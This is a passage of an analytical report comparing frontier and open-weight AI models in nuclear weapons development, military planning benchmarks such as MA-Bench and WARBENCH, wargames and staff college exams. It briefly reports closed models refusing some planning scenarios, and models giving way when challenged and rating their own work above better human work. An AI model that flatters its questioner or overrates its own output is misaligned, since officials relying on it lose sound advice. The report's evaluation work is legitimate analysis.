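If design takes up a share s of a programme's time, and AI makes design k times as fast, the fraction of the original duration that remains is

1 − s + s/k

For a weaker model that makes design four times as fast and a better one that makes it ten times as fast, the results are:

| Design's share of the time | Left with the weaker model | Left with the better model | Left if design took no time |
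|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 28% | 20% |

In a ten-year programme, the better model saves less than four months more than the weaker one if design takes 20% of the time, and over fourteen months more if design takes 80%. The programme finishes sooner only if the rest of the work has to wait for the design. If engineers spend four years on the design while builders spend six on the factory, finishing the design faster doesn't produce the first weapon any sooner.

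The formula doesn't count the tests a better model could save by producing better designs, which could matter more than its speed. For example, a programme with five rounds of work, each with two months of design and ten months of building and testing, takes 60 months. The weaker model cuts this to 52.5 months and the better one to 51. If the better model's designs also work after four rounds instead of five, the programme takes less than 41 months. Avoiding the fifth round saves about ten months, compared with six weeks from the better model's extra speed. There is little public evidence on how many rounds of testing a better model would save in a real programme.

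Both calculations assume that a state keeps the weaker model throughout. If open-weight models stay four months behind frontier models, the state can keep upgrading. Even if it did nothing for four months and then took the same steps as a rival with frontier models, it would have an equally good model at each step and would finish four months after the rival. If it works during those four months, it should finish sooner. The lag therefore delays the programme by at most four months, however much of the work is design. If the tenfold model in the example arrives four months late and the state uses the fourfold one until then, the delay is 2.4 months.

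This limit applies only if the two states have equally good laboratories, data and factories, and if the lag stays the same. The lag must also be measured against the models the rival uses, which may be unreleased. But for a ten-year programme, even a one-year lag would be a modest delay.

### Aires Tide

The clearest measured result comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons. In June 2026 it announced Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, which would normally take about two years.

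The AI chose the internal shape and structure of the vehicle, including where to put sensors. Sandia's project lead, Daniel Turner, explained in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that an engineer would ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without overheating, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Engineers used to set up each simulation by hand.

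NNSA (2026) says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia's dates make it about five times faster, at five months instead of the usual two years. Those five months end before the first flight in May, when researchers dropped a half-scale version from a balloon. Including that flight, the project took more than seven months, although it is unclear whether the usual two years include a flight.

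It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI, because neither announcement separates its contribution from those of printing and computing. The team printed the body of the full-size vehicle as seven nested pieces in less than six days, and Sandia says printing them at the same time significantly reduced time and cost. The researchers also had some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Turner told SIGNAL Media that one difficulty was getting laboratories in different places to communicate and share design files, which a better model would not necessarily fix.

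Aires Tide is a demonstrator that Sandia does not intend to produce. It has no warhead, and its designers did not have to show that it would work after decades in storage. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, accepts that thermonuclear warheads take years to develop and that no "silver bullet" is likely to change this (Williams, 2026, *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*). The fivefold gain is therefore better evidence about aerospace parts that engineers can simulate and print than about whole weapons.

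The project did not use the newest model available. SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the project's tools. This is presumably o3, which OpenAI had replaced with GPT-5 before the project began. By April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, so a state relying on open-weight models could have had a comparable language model within a month or so of the project's end. The supercomputers, simulation software and test data would have been much harder to get.

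### Frontier models on isolated networks

The weapons laboratories keep their most sensitive data on computers with no internet connection, so they can't use a closed model through its developer's API. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative instead brought o3's weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards, according to a Vox passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. At the end of August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, which it called OpenAI's latest reasoning model, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month.

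The Venado supercomputer runs on a classified network, and researchers at all the NNSA laboratories can use it. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that one of its first uses was research into how plutonium ages, which matters for estimating how long existing weapons will last. A model can help researchers learn more from measurements they already have, but it can't make a sample age faster.

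Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes scientists at Los Alamos who increasingly rely on AI and say it approaches hard problems in unexpected ways. One physicist, who uses AI to help run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called it "just more math". These accounts are good evidence that scientists find AI useful, but they don't measure how much faster the work goes.

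Isolation tends to leave laboratories with older models. If a laboratory updates its model once a year and each installation takes three months, its model is between three and fifteen months old, and nine on average. A rival might install a new open-weight model every three months and take one month to do so. If those models start four months behind the frontier, its model would be between five and eight months behind. The rival would usually have the better model, even though the laboratory has access to frontier models.

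Whether isolation also pushes laboratories towards open-weight models depends on their relations with developers. OpenAI gave Los Alamos a closed model that the laboratory could run privately and that OpenAI could not withdraw remotely, so the laboratory had little need for open weights. A country whose laboratories can't get such a delivery has to use open-weight models or train its own.

The American laboratories plan to stay with closed models. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes agents built on the best reasoning models from American companies, with versions tuned for the department and NNSA. Much less is publicly known about the models China's weapons laboratories use. American developers are unlikely to send them weights, so these laboratories presumably use Chinese models. They can run any of the leading Chinese open-weight models on their own machines,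 and may also have unreleased models.

### The Genesis Mission

Aires Tide was the first demonstration from the Genesis Mission, an American programme to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, experimental facilities and data with AI. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). That would take an average gain of about 7% a year, far below the figures for Aires Tide.

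Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that seven of the programme's 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. Some involve detecting nuclear threats and tracing radioactive material. Others address the slow parts of weapons work, where the department wants AI to schedule and steer experiments, help with safety planning at dangerous sites, and speed up the handoff from weapons designers to producers.

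Another plan is to search the department's archive, which includes classified test results, handwritten notes and photographic film. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, told the magazine there was "no doubt" interesting material in it that nobody had found. Reading old documents seems close to a threshold task. A rival would find the archive much harder to copy than the model.

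So far, most of this is only planned. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that the challenges come largely from projects already under way at the national laboratories, and recommends that the department define its goals more clearly. In July 2026 the department chose Los Alamos and Sandia to lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). Lawrence Livermore is combining AI with large fusion simulations, but its article *Breaking the ICE* describes only what the work could do.

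### What civilian scientists report

Researchers outside the weapons laboratories have used newer models more freely, and there is much more evidence of what they gained. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

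About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its work. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has a little over five left.

The scientists estimated their own time savings, which people often do badly. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The seven-hour estimate could therefore be too high. This is less of a problem for the finding about bottlenecks, because frequent users are the most likely to have run into the next obstacle.

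The results for engineering are the most relevant to weapons. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that close to a third of respondents in the physical sciences and engineering were held back mainly by experiments or data collection, compared with nearly a quarter of all respondents. Codreanu told Gamble that a researcher in a computational field can form and test an idea entirely on a computer. In physical fields, checking the model's answer often means doing the experiment.

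Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) puts numbers on this difference. Its researchers studied about 207,000 sessions in which scientists used Claude, surveyed 528 scientists and built an economic model of research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports the following estimates of how many times as much research each field could produce on the same budget:

| Scenario | Computing | Chemistry |
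|---|---|---|
| Current AI, widely adopted | 1.96 | 1.41 |
| AI does all the non-physical work | 15–16 | 3–4 |

Scientists in laboratory fields such as chemistry spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If AI did everything else instantly, a single project would still take 40% of its original time, so it would go 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic's figure of three to four times is for a field's total output on a fixed budget, so it is not directly comparable. All these figures are scenarios, and the model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, which is very high in weapons research.

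Actual use of AI follows a similar pattern. Collecting data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only about 12% of Claude sessions, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026). *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Older models can already do much of this work, so a scientist who mainly wants help with papers may gain little from the newest one.

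### Results from the strongest models

The strongest models have an advantage on hard theoretical problems, such as the quantum computing conjecture that an unreleased Anthropic model proved. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation in a simplified theory of particles. Physicists do such calculations in levels called loops, and each extra loop makes the result more accurate but much harder to obtain. Claude completed the nine-loop calculation within about a month.

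Von Hippel chose the problem because it seemed computationally out of reach, even though researchers knew in principle how to solve it. The problem is relevant to weapons research, which also involves large calculations based on known physics. But no one seems to have published a test of an older or open-weight model on the same problem. An open-weight model might need more time and a better harness, or it might fail completely.

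A model that can solve hard problems may still be poor at choosing which ones are worth solving. The physicist Matthew Schwartz let Claude look for problems that suited its abilities, and it found uses for the same kind of exact calculation in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the results were at first correct but unremarkable, so Schwartz brought in specialists to steer the work (Schwartz, 2026, *Claude-shaped science*). A weapons laboratory would need specialists with security clearances to steer its work, and a better model could reduce that need only if it also had better scientific judgement.

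A model with good judgement would be especially valuable to a laboratory with a long backlog of untested designs. If one in 200 plausible designs works and the laboratory can test ten, it has a 5% chance of finding one that works. If a better model can narrow the list until one in 20 works, ten tests give a 40% chance, and the laboratory doesn't have to build another test site. A better model might therefore be more useful for choosing experiments than for coming up with new ideas.

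### Could research agents produce a surprise weapon?

A state with the best research agents might find a weapon that its rivals had not thought of and have it ready before they could respond. The agents could combine results from distant fields, run thousands of simulations and work day and night. The discovery of weaknesses that specialists had missed in established cryptography makes this more plausible. A lead of a few months in AI could matter a great deal if it also produced a lead in weapons.

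Williams makes a more limited version of this argument. He wants the United States to be able to field new nuclear weapons quickly in response to unexpected threats, and thinks this ability would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new nuclear weapons of their own. AI and 3D printing are central to the plan. But Williams runs the agency that would receive the money, and the only system he offers as proof is Aires Tide.

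One objection is that the weapon has to work outside the simulation. A simulation is only reliable if its assumptions hold for the new design, and a surprising weapon is likely to depend on conditions that nobody has measured. The state would therefore have to test it, and rivals might detect the tests with satellites and other sensors. A better AI model could reduce the number of tests, but few commanders would rely on an important weapon that had never been tested.

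Another obstacle is that weapons laboratories keep secret much of what they have learned from decades of experiments, so an outsider's model would have to work without it. Williams says that nobody can simply tell an AI to design a nuclear weapon and expect anything useful. He has an interest in reassuring people, but the point about data is sound. For the same reason, a state with a large archive and an older model may be ahead of one with a small archive and a frontier model.

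Industrial capacity takes longest to build. A design can't make up for a missing factory or a shortage of a special material, and a state that starts building the factory or producing the material may reveal what it is planning. Even if it keeps the secret, rivals' models will continue to improve. If production takes three years and rivals are four months behind in AI, their models will reach the level that produced the design more than two years before the weapon is ready. The rivals may not ask the right question, but they will have had that time to find the same idea or a defence against it.

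AI may also be steering scientists away from surprising ideas. Gamble reports that nearly half of the scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, but most said it gave them more access to ideas from other disciplines. Weapons scientists might react differently, because a government can order them to pursue a risky idea.

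These objections are much weaker for weapons made from parts already in production. An army with a hundred thousand drones could change how the drones find targets or work together by installing new software. It would need no new factory, and it could do most of the testing in simulation and the rest on a small range. Design might really be 80% of the work or more, and the whole project might take months instead of years. A four-month lead could be enough to use the new method in battle before the enemy had anything similar.

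## Experiments in operational planning and wargaming

Operational planning turns a political aim, such as reopening a blocked strait, into orders that ships, aircraft and troops can carry out. Nobody can rehearse a whole campaign against the real enemy, so evidence on how much a better AI model helps comes from written tests and from wargames, in which officers move each side's forces in turn and judge the results.

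A military staff may work on a plan for weeks, and the decisions in it depend on one another. The choice of port limits how much fuel arrives, the fuel limits how many aircraft can fly, and that number determines when a landing can begin. The enemy adapts in the meantime. Under American doctrine, the staff starts with mission analysis, which means working out what the problem is. It then drafts several courses of action (outlines of ways to carry out the mission), tests them in a wargame, compares them and writes the orders.

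### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a plan consists of 50 linked decisions, and one bad decision ruins it. A model that gets each decision right 99% of the time produces a sound plan 61% of the time (0.99^50), while a model that gets each right 97% of the time does so 22% of the time. That two-point difference per decision equals about 195 points on CAISI's scale, less than half the gap CAISI found between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Long plans could therefore separate models that look almost equal on short tests, just as long cyber attacks do.

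Checking reduces the difference between the two models. If officers catch two out of every three errors before the next decision, the weaker model's plans are sound 61% of the time, as often as the stronger model's plans without checks. With the same checks, the stronger model reaches 85%. The calculation also overstates how often real plans fail, because a staff can often repair a bad decision later. The best model should have the largest advantage on tasks with many steps and little supervision.

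### MA-Bench: the first step of a plan

The most recent test covers only mission analysis. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models the documents a staff might receive at the start of a crisis and had each write a brief of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts invented ten crises in real places. In one, the United States has declared a no-fly zone off Cuba to protect civilians, and the staff must also plan for regime change without letting those plans affect the protective mission. Each crisis comes with ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence summaries, lists of forces and legal annexes, and some of their figures conflict.

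The experts also wrote 1,257 items for grading the briefs. Most are requirements, worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on their importance. A brief can meet some of them by repeating a fact from one document, but others call for a judgement that appears in none. The remaining items are specific mistakes, such as treating an uncertain intelligence assessment as fact, which cost 5 or 9 points. The score is

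(points for requirements met − points lost for mistakes) / total points available

A perfect brief scores 1. If a crisis had three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points, a brief that met all three but contained one nine-point mistake would score 7/16, or 0.44.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 graded the briefs. On a sample, it agreed with the majority of four trained planners on 78% of items, and it agreed with individual planners about as closely as they agreed with each other. Models from Google and Anthropic, acting as alternative judges, ranked the contestants in nearly the same order. These are some of the results:

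| Model | Type | Score | 95% interval | Mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | 0.574 | 0.504–0.646 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0.540 | 0.458–0.625 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.514 | 0.427–0.600 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 0.505 | 0.431–0.579 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 0.485 | 0.411–0.556 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 0.481 | 0.414–0.550 | 5.0 |
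| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 0.428 | 0.282–0.558 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 0.359 | 0.272–0.444 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.340 | 0.256–0.425 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 0.302 | 0.229–0.380 | 4.5 |

GLM-5.3 came fourth of the twenty. It got 56% of the items right, compared with 62% for Muse Spark 1.3, and scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Ten crises are too few to show whether GLM-5.3 is really behind Muse Spark or ahead of Astra. On AISI's cyber ranges, however, Astra clearly led open-weight models.

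GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were among the best open-weight models when the test came out in October 2026, but Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The test also left out some of the strongest closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't show how large the gap between open-weight and closed models was in December.

Fable 5.1 scored poorly because Anthropic's content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs, including all those on one crisis. Excluding those nine, it would have scored 0.510, level with Opus 5. A government that had only the public version could therefore find the model unusable in some crises.

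The word limit may have helped the open-weight models. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed it, scores rose by 0.098 on average and Opus 5 moved into first place with 0.699. If GLM-5.3 gained the average amount, it would score about 0.60, and the gap to the leader would grow from 0.07 to 0.10. Some of Opus 5's gain may come from writing more, and a busy commander might not want longer answers.

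A better model helps with this work. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released by early 2026. At that pace, the gap of 0.07 between GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark equals about four months of progress, which is roughly how far open-weight models generally lag. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

All the models were weak at judgement, and a four-month lead doesn't remove this weakness. They met 58% of the requirements that could be answered from a single document, but only 33% of those that called for a judgement. Most failures were omissions, which are hard for a reader to notice because nothing in the brief is wrong. The models were especially poor at working out what the commander would need to know before making later decisions.

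No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so it is unclear how good a score of 0.57 is. A planning team would need a week or more for each brief. The models also got all the documents at once and wrote a single brief, so the test can't show how errors add up over a whole plan.

### WARBENCH: decisions in battle

Closed models had a clearer lead in *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026), which tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with countries and places disguised. Each model had to write a course of action for one side. The scenarios are limited to particular engagements, so they are closer to battlefield tactics than to campaign planning.

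A plan could earn three points for choosing the right targets, three for assigning suitable forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. Three AI models did the scoring, and the total divided by ten gives a score between 0 and 1. The averages over all scenarios in this table follow from the published scores by terrain:

| Scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 (best closed) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (weakest closed) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (best open-weight) |
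|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Open country or desert | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Cities | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Evenly matched forces | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| One side more than three times as strong | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The gap between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 was 0.07 when the forces were evenly matched and 0.16 when they were very unequal, which fits the idea that a better model matters more on harder problems. The closed models also complied with the laws of war in 85% to 92% of decisions, compared with 76% to 82% for the large open-weight models. But they refused 8% to 18% of scenarios, while the large open-weight models refused at most 5%.

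The open-weight models may not have been the best available at the time. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026 with DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They included no GLM or Kimi model, although CAISI had found a few months earlier that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model on a cyber test.

The closed models may also have memorised more of the history. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that a model seemed to recognise, but they could run their more sensitive check only on open-weight models because it needs access to a model's internal probabilities. Two of the closed models tested and one of the open-weight models also served as judges.

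Newer open-weight models have probably caught up with at least some of those closed models. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every open-weight model in WARBENCH but scored lower than five open-weight models in MA-Bench, where GLM-5.3's lead over it is too large to be chance. Confirming this would require a new run of WARBENCH, because the two tests measure different skills and MA-Bench did not include Opus 4.6.

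By contrast, the three laptop-sized models in WARBENCH averaged about 0.2, and they got worse when Li and colleagues compressed them to run faster. Two of the three dated from 2024. In MA-Bench, Gemma 4 31B came last but was not far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. A headquarters with only a few consumer graphics cards may be able to use such a model for simple planning, but the results would be much worse.

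### The Air Force's planning sprints

In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of experiments called DASH, in which software companies built planning tools and competed with human staff. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second experiment, the AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

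The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the AI tools as about as accurate as the human staff. It also reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, someone would have to find about 90 flawed plans among each company's solutions to each problem.

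In the third experiment, tools from six companies competed with American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable, compared with 48% of those the personnel produced. The tools took less than a minute, and the personnel took about 19 minutes.

The problems put the human planners at a disadvantage, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The planners were mostly air specialists and had an hour to solve unfamiliar problems that also involved ships and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone got about 20 pages of background beforehand, which only the software could recall perfectly.

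The Air Force did not name the companies or their models, so the 97% can't be credited to a frontier model. The figure also came from the best of six tools, and the company behind that tool had reorganised all the spreadsheets and rewritten the background documents so that its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

The Air Force describes 13 steps for reaching a plan that forces can carry out, and generating courses of action is only one of them. If the other twelve took ten hours, cutting this step from 19 minutes to one minute would shorten the process by about 3%. The experiment did not test tools for the other steps, though companies could build them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored software that supports the whole planning cycle.

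### Army and NATO wargames

The Army War College had worse results with an older model. In May 2025, its staff ran a week-long wargame that used secret information and Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI, which also developed MA-Bench. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them, could not reason reliably about geography, and forgot earlier rounds unless users managed its memory. These problems remained because the software contract did not allow the government to fund improvements.

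In July, a team in another of the college's games asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but required resources the team did not have, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) believe the team nearly lost the game because of this, though they call their evidence anecdotal.

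Wilcox and Metcalf report that Donovan was running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, so the trials are poor evidence of what frontier models could do even in 2025. The college, like the isolated weapons laboratories, was using a closed model that was no longer the newest.

The Army's Command and General Staff College dealt with several of the same weaknesses by adding structure around the model. On 12 November 2025, 32 officers in two groups used an AI agent to judge the results of each turn in a wargame about a Pacific conflict. Williams, Joyce and colleagues, who include instructors and students from the exercise, describe it in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. A numbered grid gave the agent the units' locations, and tables gave it the chance that a missile would destroy its target. Officers entered moves in a fixed spreadsheet format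 and restated the situation when the agent ran out of memory.

Together, the two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two each. In the sixth turn, the agent spotted a fuel shortage that the officers planning supplies had missed. But the officers had to correct the agent too, for example when it underestimated enemy missile attacks. They spent 60 to 90 seconds checking each turn, so errors had less chance to add up.

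Hauck (2026) reports in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* that the students and instructors built the agent in a little over a week, at no extra cost, on the Army's existing Vantage data platform. Williams, Joyce and colleagues add that earlier versions without this structure lost track of the situation or favoured their own side. Neither account names the underlying model. The evidence for better plans is weaker than the evidence for speed, because it consists mainly of the organisers' observations and no independent judges scored the plans without knowing which groups had used AI.

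NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway got a similar result later that month, described in *From Strategy to Code* (2025). When AI played a whole wargame by itself, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When people and AI played together, the AI explained the rules well but applied them poorly. Its play improved significantly once the organisers put the rules in a structured format. The centre published no scores and did not name the model.

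### Model, data and software

Bad information can harm a plan more than using a weaker model does. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the facts in the WARBENCH scenarios with conflicting reports, Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. That drop is almost three times the gap between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 when both have good information. An army with an open-weight model and reliable data could therefore plan better than one with a frontier model and conflicting reports.

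Missing information lowered scores less. With 40% of the scenario removed, Opus 4.6 scored 0.74, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.2 scored with the full scenario. With 60% removed, Opus 4.6 fell to 0.52. The models rarely became more cautious as information was removed. When only troop numbers were left, they often just compared the two sides' totals.

Software can also make a large difference. According to the U.S. Air Force, changing one algorithm in the second DASH experiment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That increase is equivalent to about 235 points on CAISI's scale. Ordinary software does well at many of the tasks that Donovan failed, such as calculating how long a convoy will take. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* recommends combining language models with software that follows explicit rules.

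For some parts of planning, a specialised program may be better than any language model. The US Marine Corps has organised a tournament, due to run from December 2026 to April 2027, in which military personnel will play against AI in a professional wargame with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that the AI opponent uses game theory to choose and adapt its moves. A language model only helps the human players review their decisions after a game.

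As with harnesses for cyber attacks, the side with the frontier model can use the same software, but its advantage still shrinks on any task that ordinary software can take over. The tasks left to the model mainly require judgement, such as noticing that two aims conflict or guessing how the enemy will respond. In MA-Bench, the best closed models were only slightly better overall than the best open-weight one, and even the closed ones missed much of what the planners wanted.

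A better model may help less if officers distrust AI and redo all its work, or trust it too much and miss its mistakes. Some DASH participants began as sceptics and came to see the output as a useful starting point, whereas the War College team trusted a bad plan. A more reliable model makes fewer mistakes, but officers may also check its work less carefully.

How a staff runs its wargames may also be a limit. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargame designer, says that language models can now play a decent but imperfect enemy, and that staffs can run a scenario thousands of times before people play it. Most designers already have such tools, but many use them only to speed up familiar work. The results also depend on whether the simulated enemy behaves like the real one. Cohen's *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026) argues that even a model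 that mirrored human decisions would miss how strange real people are.

Specialised software with an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier would probably do as well as a frontier model at routine staff work, such as summarising orders, tracking supplies and drafting options for officers to check. A frontier model should do better on a long plan with little human checking, because errors compound from step to step, but no published experiment has measured how large its advantage is.

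### A decisive test

A good test would compare models and software separately. Teams would plan the same campaign with either a frontier model or the best open-weight model, using either a plain chat window or a full set of maps, calculators and simulators. Other teams would plan without AI. If the open-weight model matched the frontier model when both had the full software, a government could safely rely on the open-weight model. If the open-weight model with the full software beat the frontier model only when the latter had a plain chat window, the result would show that the software helps but would be little evidence of how the models compare.

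None of the published experiments pitted a side with a frontier model against a side with an older one, so the teams should play against one another for many turns. The organisers would give both sides incomplete and partly false reports and record which errors the officers caught. Judges would score the plans without knowing which model had helped write them.

The main difficulty is that detecting an advantage can take many games. If the side with the frontier model wins 60% of the time, the organisers would need about 200 games for an 80% chance of detecting its advantage. At one game a week, that would take nearly four years. If that side wins 80% of the time, about 20 games would be enough. A practical compromise would be to have AI agents play hundreds of games against each other in a simulator, then use a few games with real staffs to test whether the advantage remains when officers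 check the work and make the decisions.

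## Strategic analysis: staff college exams, forecasting and simulated crises

Strategic analysts help a government's leaders understand what other states are doing and decide how to respond. They summarise reports, judge rivals' intentions, forecast events and give advice in a crisis. A more capable AI model is worth having for this work only if it gives better answers and someone can recognise that they are better.

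Better answers are easier to recognise in some tasks than in others. An analyst can check a summary against its sources the same afternoon. Forecasts take weeks or months to check, and a single forecast is weak evidence of skill. A judgement about a rival's intentions may stay unconfirmed until historians can read the archives. Advice may never be checkable, because nobody can see what would have happened if leaders had chosen differently.

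### Summaries and key findings

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) recommends language models for analysing wargame notes, which can run to hundreds of pages, because models are already good at synthesising and organising text. An open-weight model can probably do most of this work. In MA-Bench, the test of military briefs, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to the best closed models, and models in general were much better at reporting facts than at making judgements.

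Deciding which facts matter is harder. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. Epoch AI graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. The models had difficulty picking out the key findings and relied on their first attempts. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so an agency that let a model choose between its own summary and an analyst's might discard the better one.

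The choice of model still made a large difference. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's general index. An intelligence agency therefore can't rely on a general index to choose a model. It would have to test the candidates on its own reports and have experienced analysts grade the results.

### An oral exam at the Army War College

Senior officers studying at the US Army War College take an oral exam after their core courses. The examiners pick three questions from a list of 12, hear an answer of about five minutes to each, and then ask whatever they like for ten minutes. In February and March 2026, three panels gave this exam to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 through the models' voice modes. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026), which calls the test MilBench, reports that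 no examiner failed any of the models.

The examiners graded strategic thinking, communication and the ability to combine ideas from different courses. Claude averaged 3.98 on the college's scale, an A, and the other models averaged between 3.28 and 3.38, a B-plus. The models had no course materials.

ChatGPT's pass was slightly generous, because a student needs at least a B in each category and its lowest category grade was a B-minus. All eight examiners knew they were talking to an AI, and their standards varied. One gave grades in the A range but predicted below-average or failing grades in a survey afterwards. Claude got the highest grades from every panel, but the evidence for its lead is weaker than the published significance test suggests, because the test treats 57 category grades as independent observations when each exam produced several related grades.

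The voice products also affected the grades. Gemini's voice became garbled after 10 to 15 minutes. ChatGPT's first answers lasted about 30 seconds, even when the examiners asked for five minutes. Claude spoke to one panel for nine or ten minutes. A written exam might have produced a smaller gap or a different winner.

Passing the exam shows that a model can recall the main ideas of strategy and apply them to a familiar question. Boyce and colleagues accept that the exam doesn't test independent decisions with serious consequences. They also found that all four models, including the one with the best grades, gave way when challenged instead of defending a position. When an examiner pointed out a planning error, Claude answered at once, "Of course. You're right." The examiner was right in that case, but an adviser who gives the same answer to a mistaken president is of little use.

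The panels examined only models with a reliable voice mode, and none was open-weight. Nobody has published a War College exam of an open-weight model, but results from other tests suggest that open-weight models have very probably reached the same level since. On CAISI's wider set of tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from December 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Five open-weight models beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in MA-Bench. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, would take the longest to match. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, cites a CAISI estimate that put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier. Even with that lag, open-weight models would have matched Opus 4.6 by October.

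### Forecasting contests

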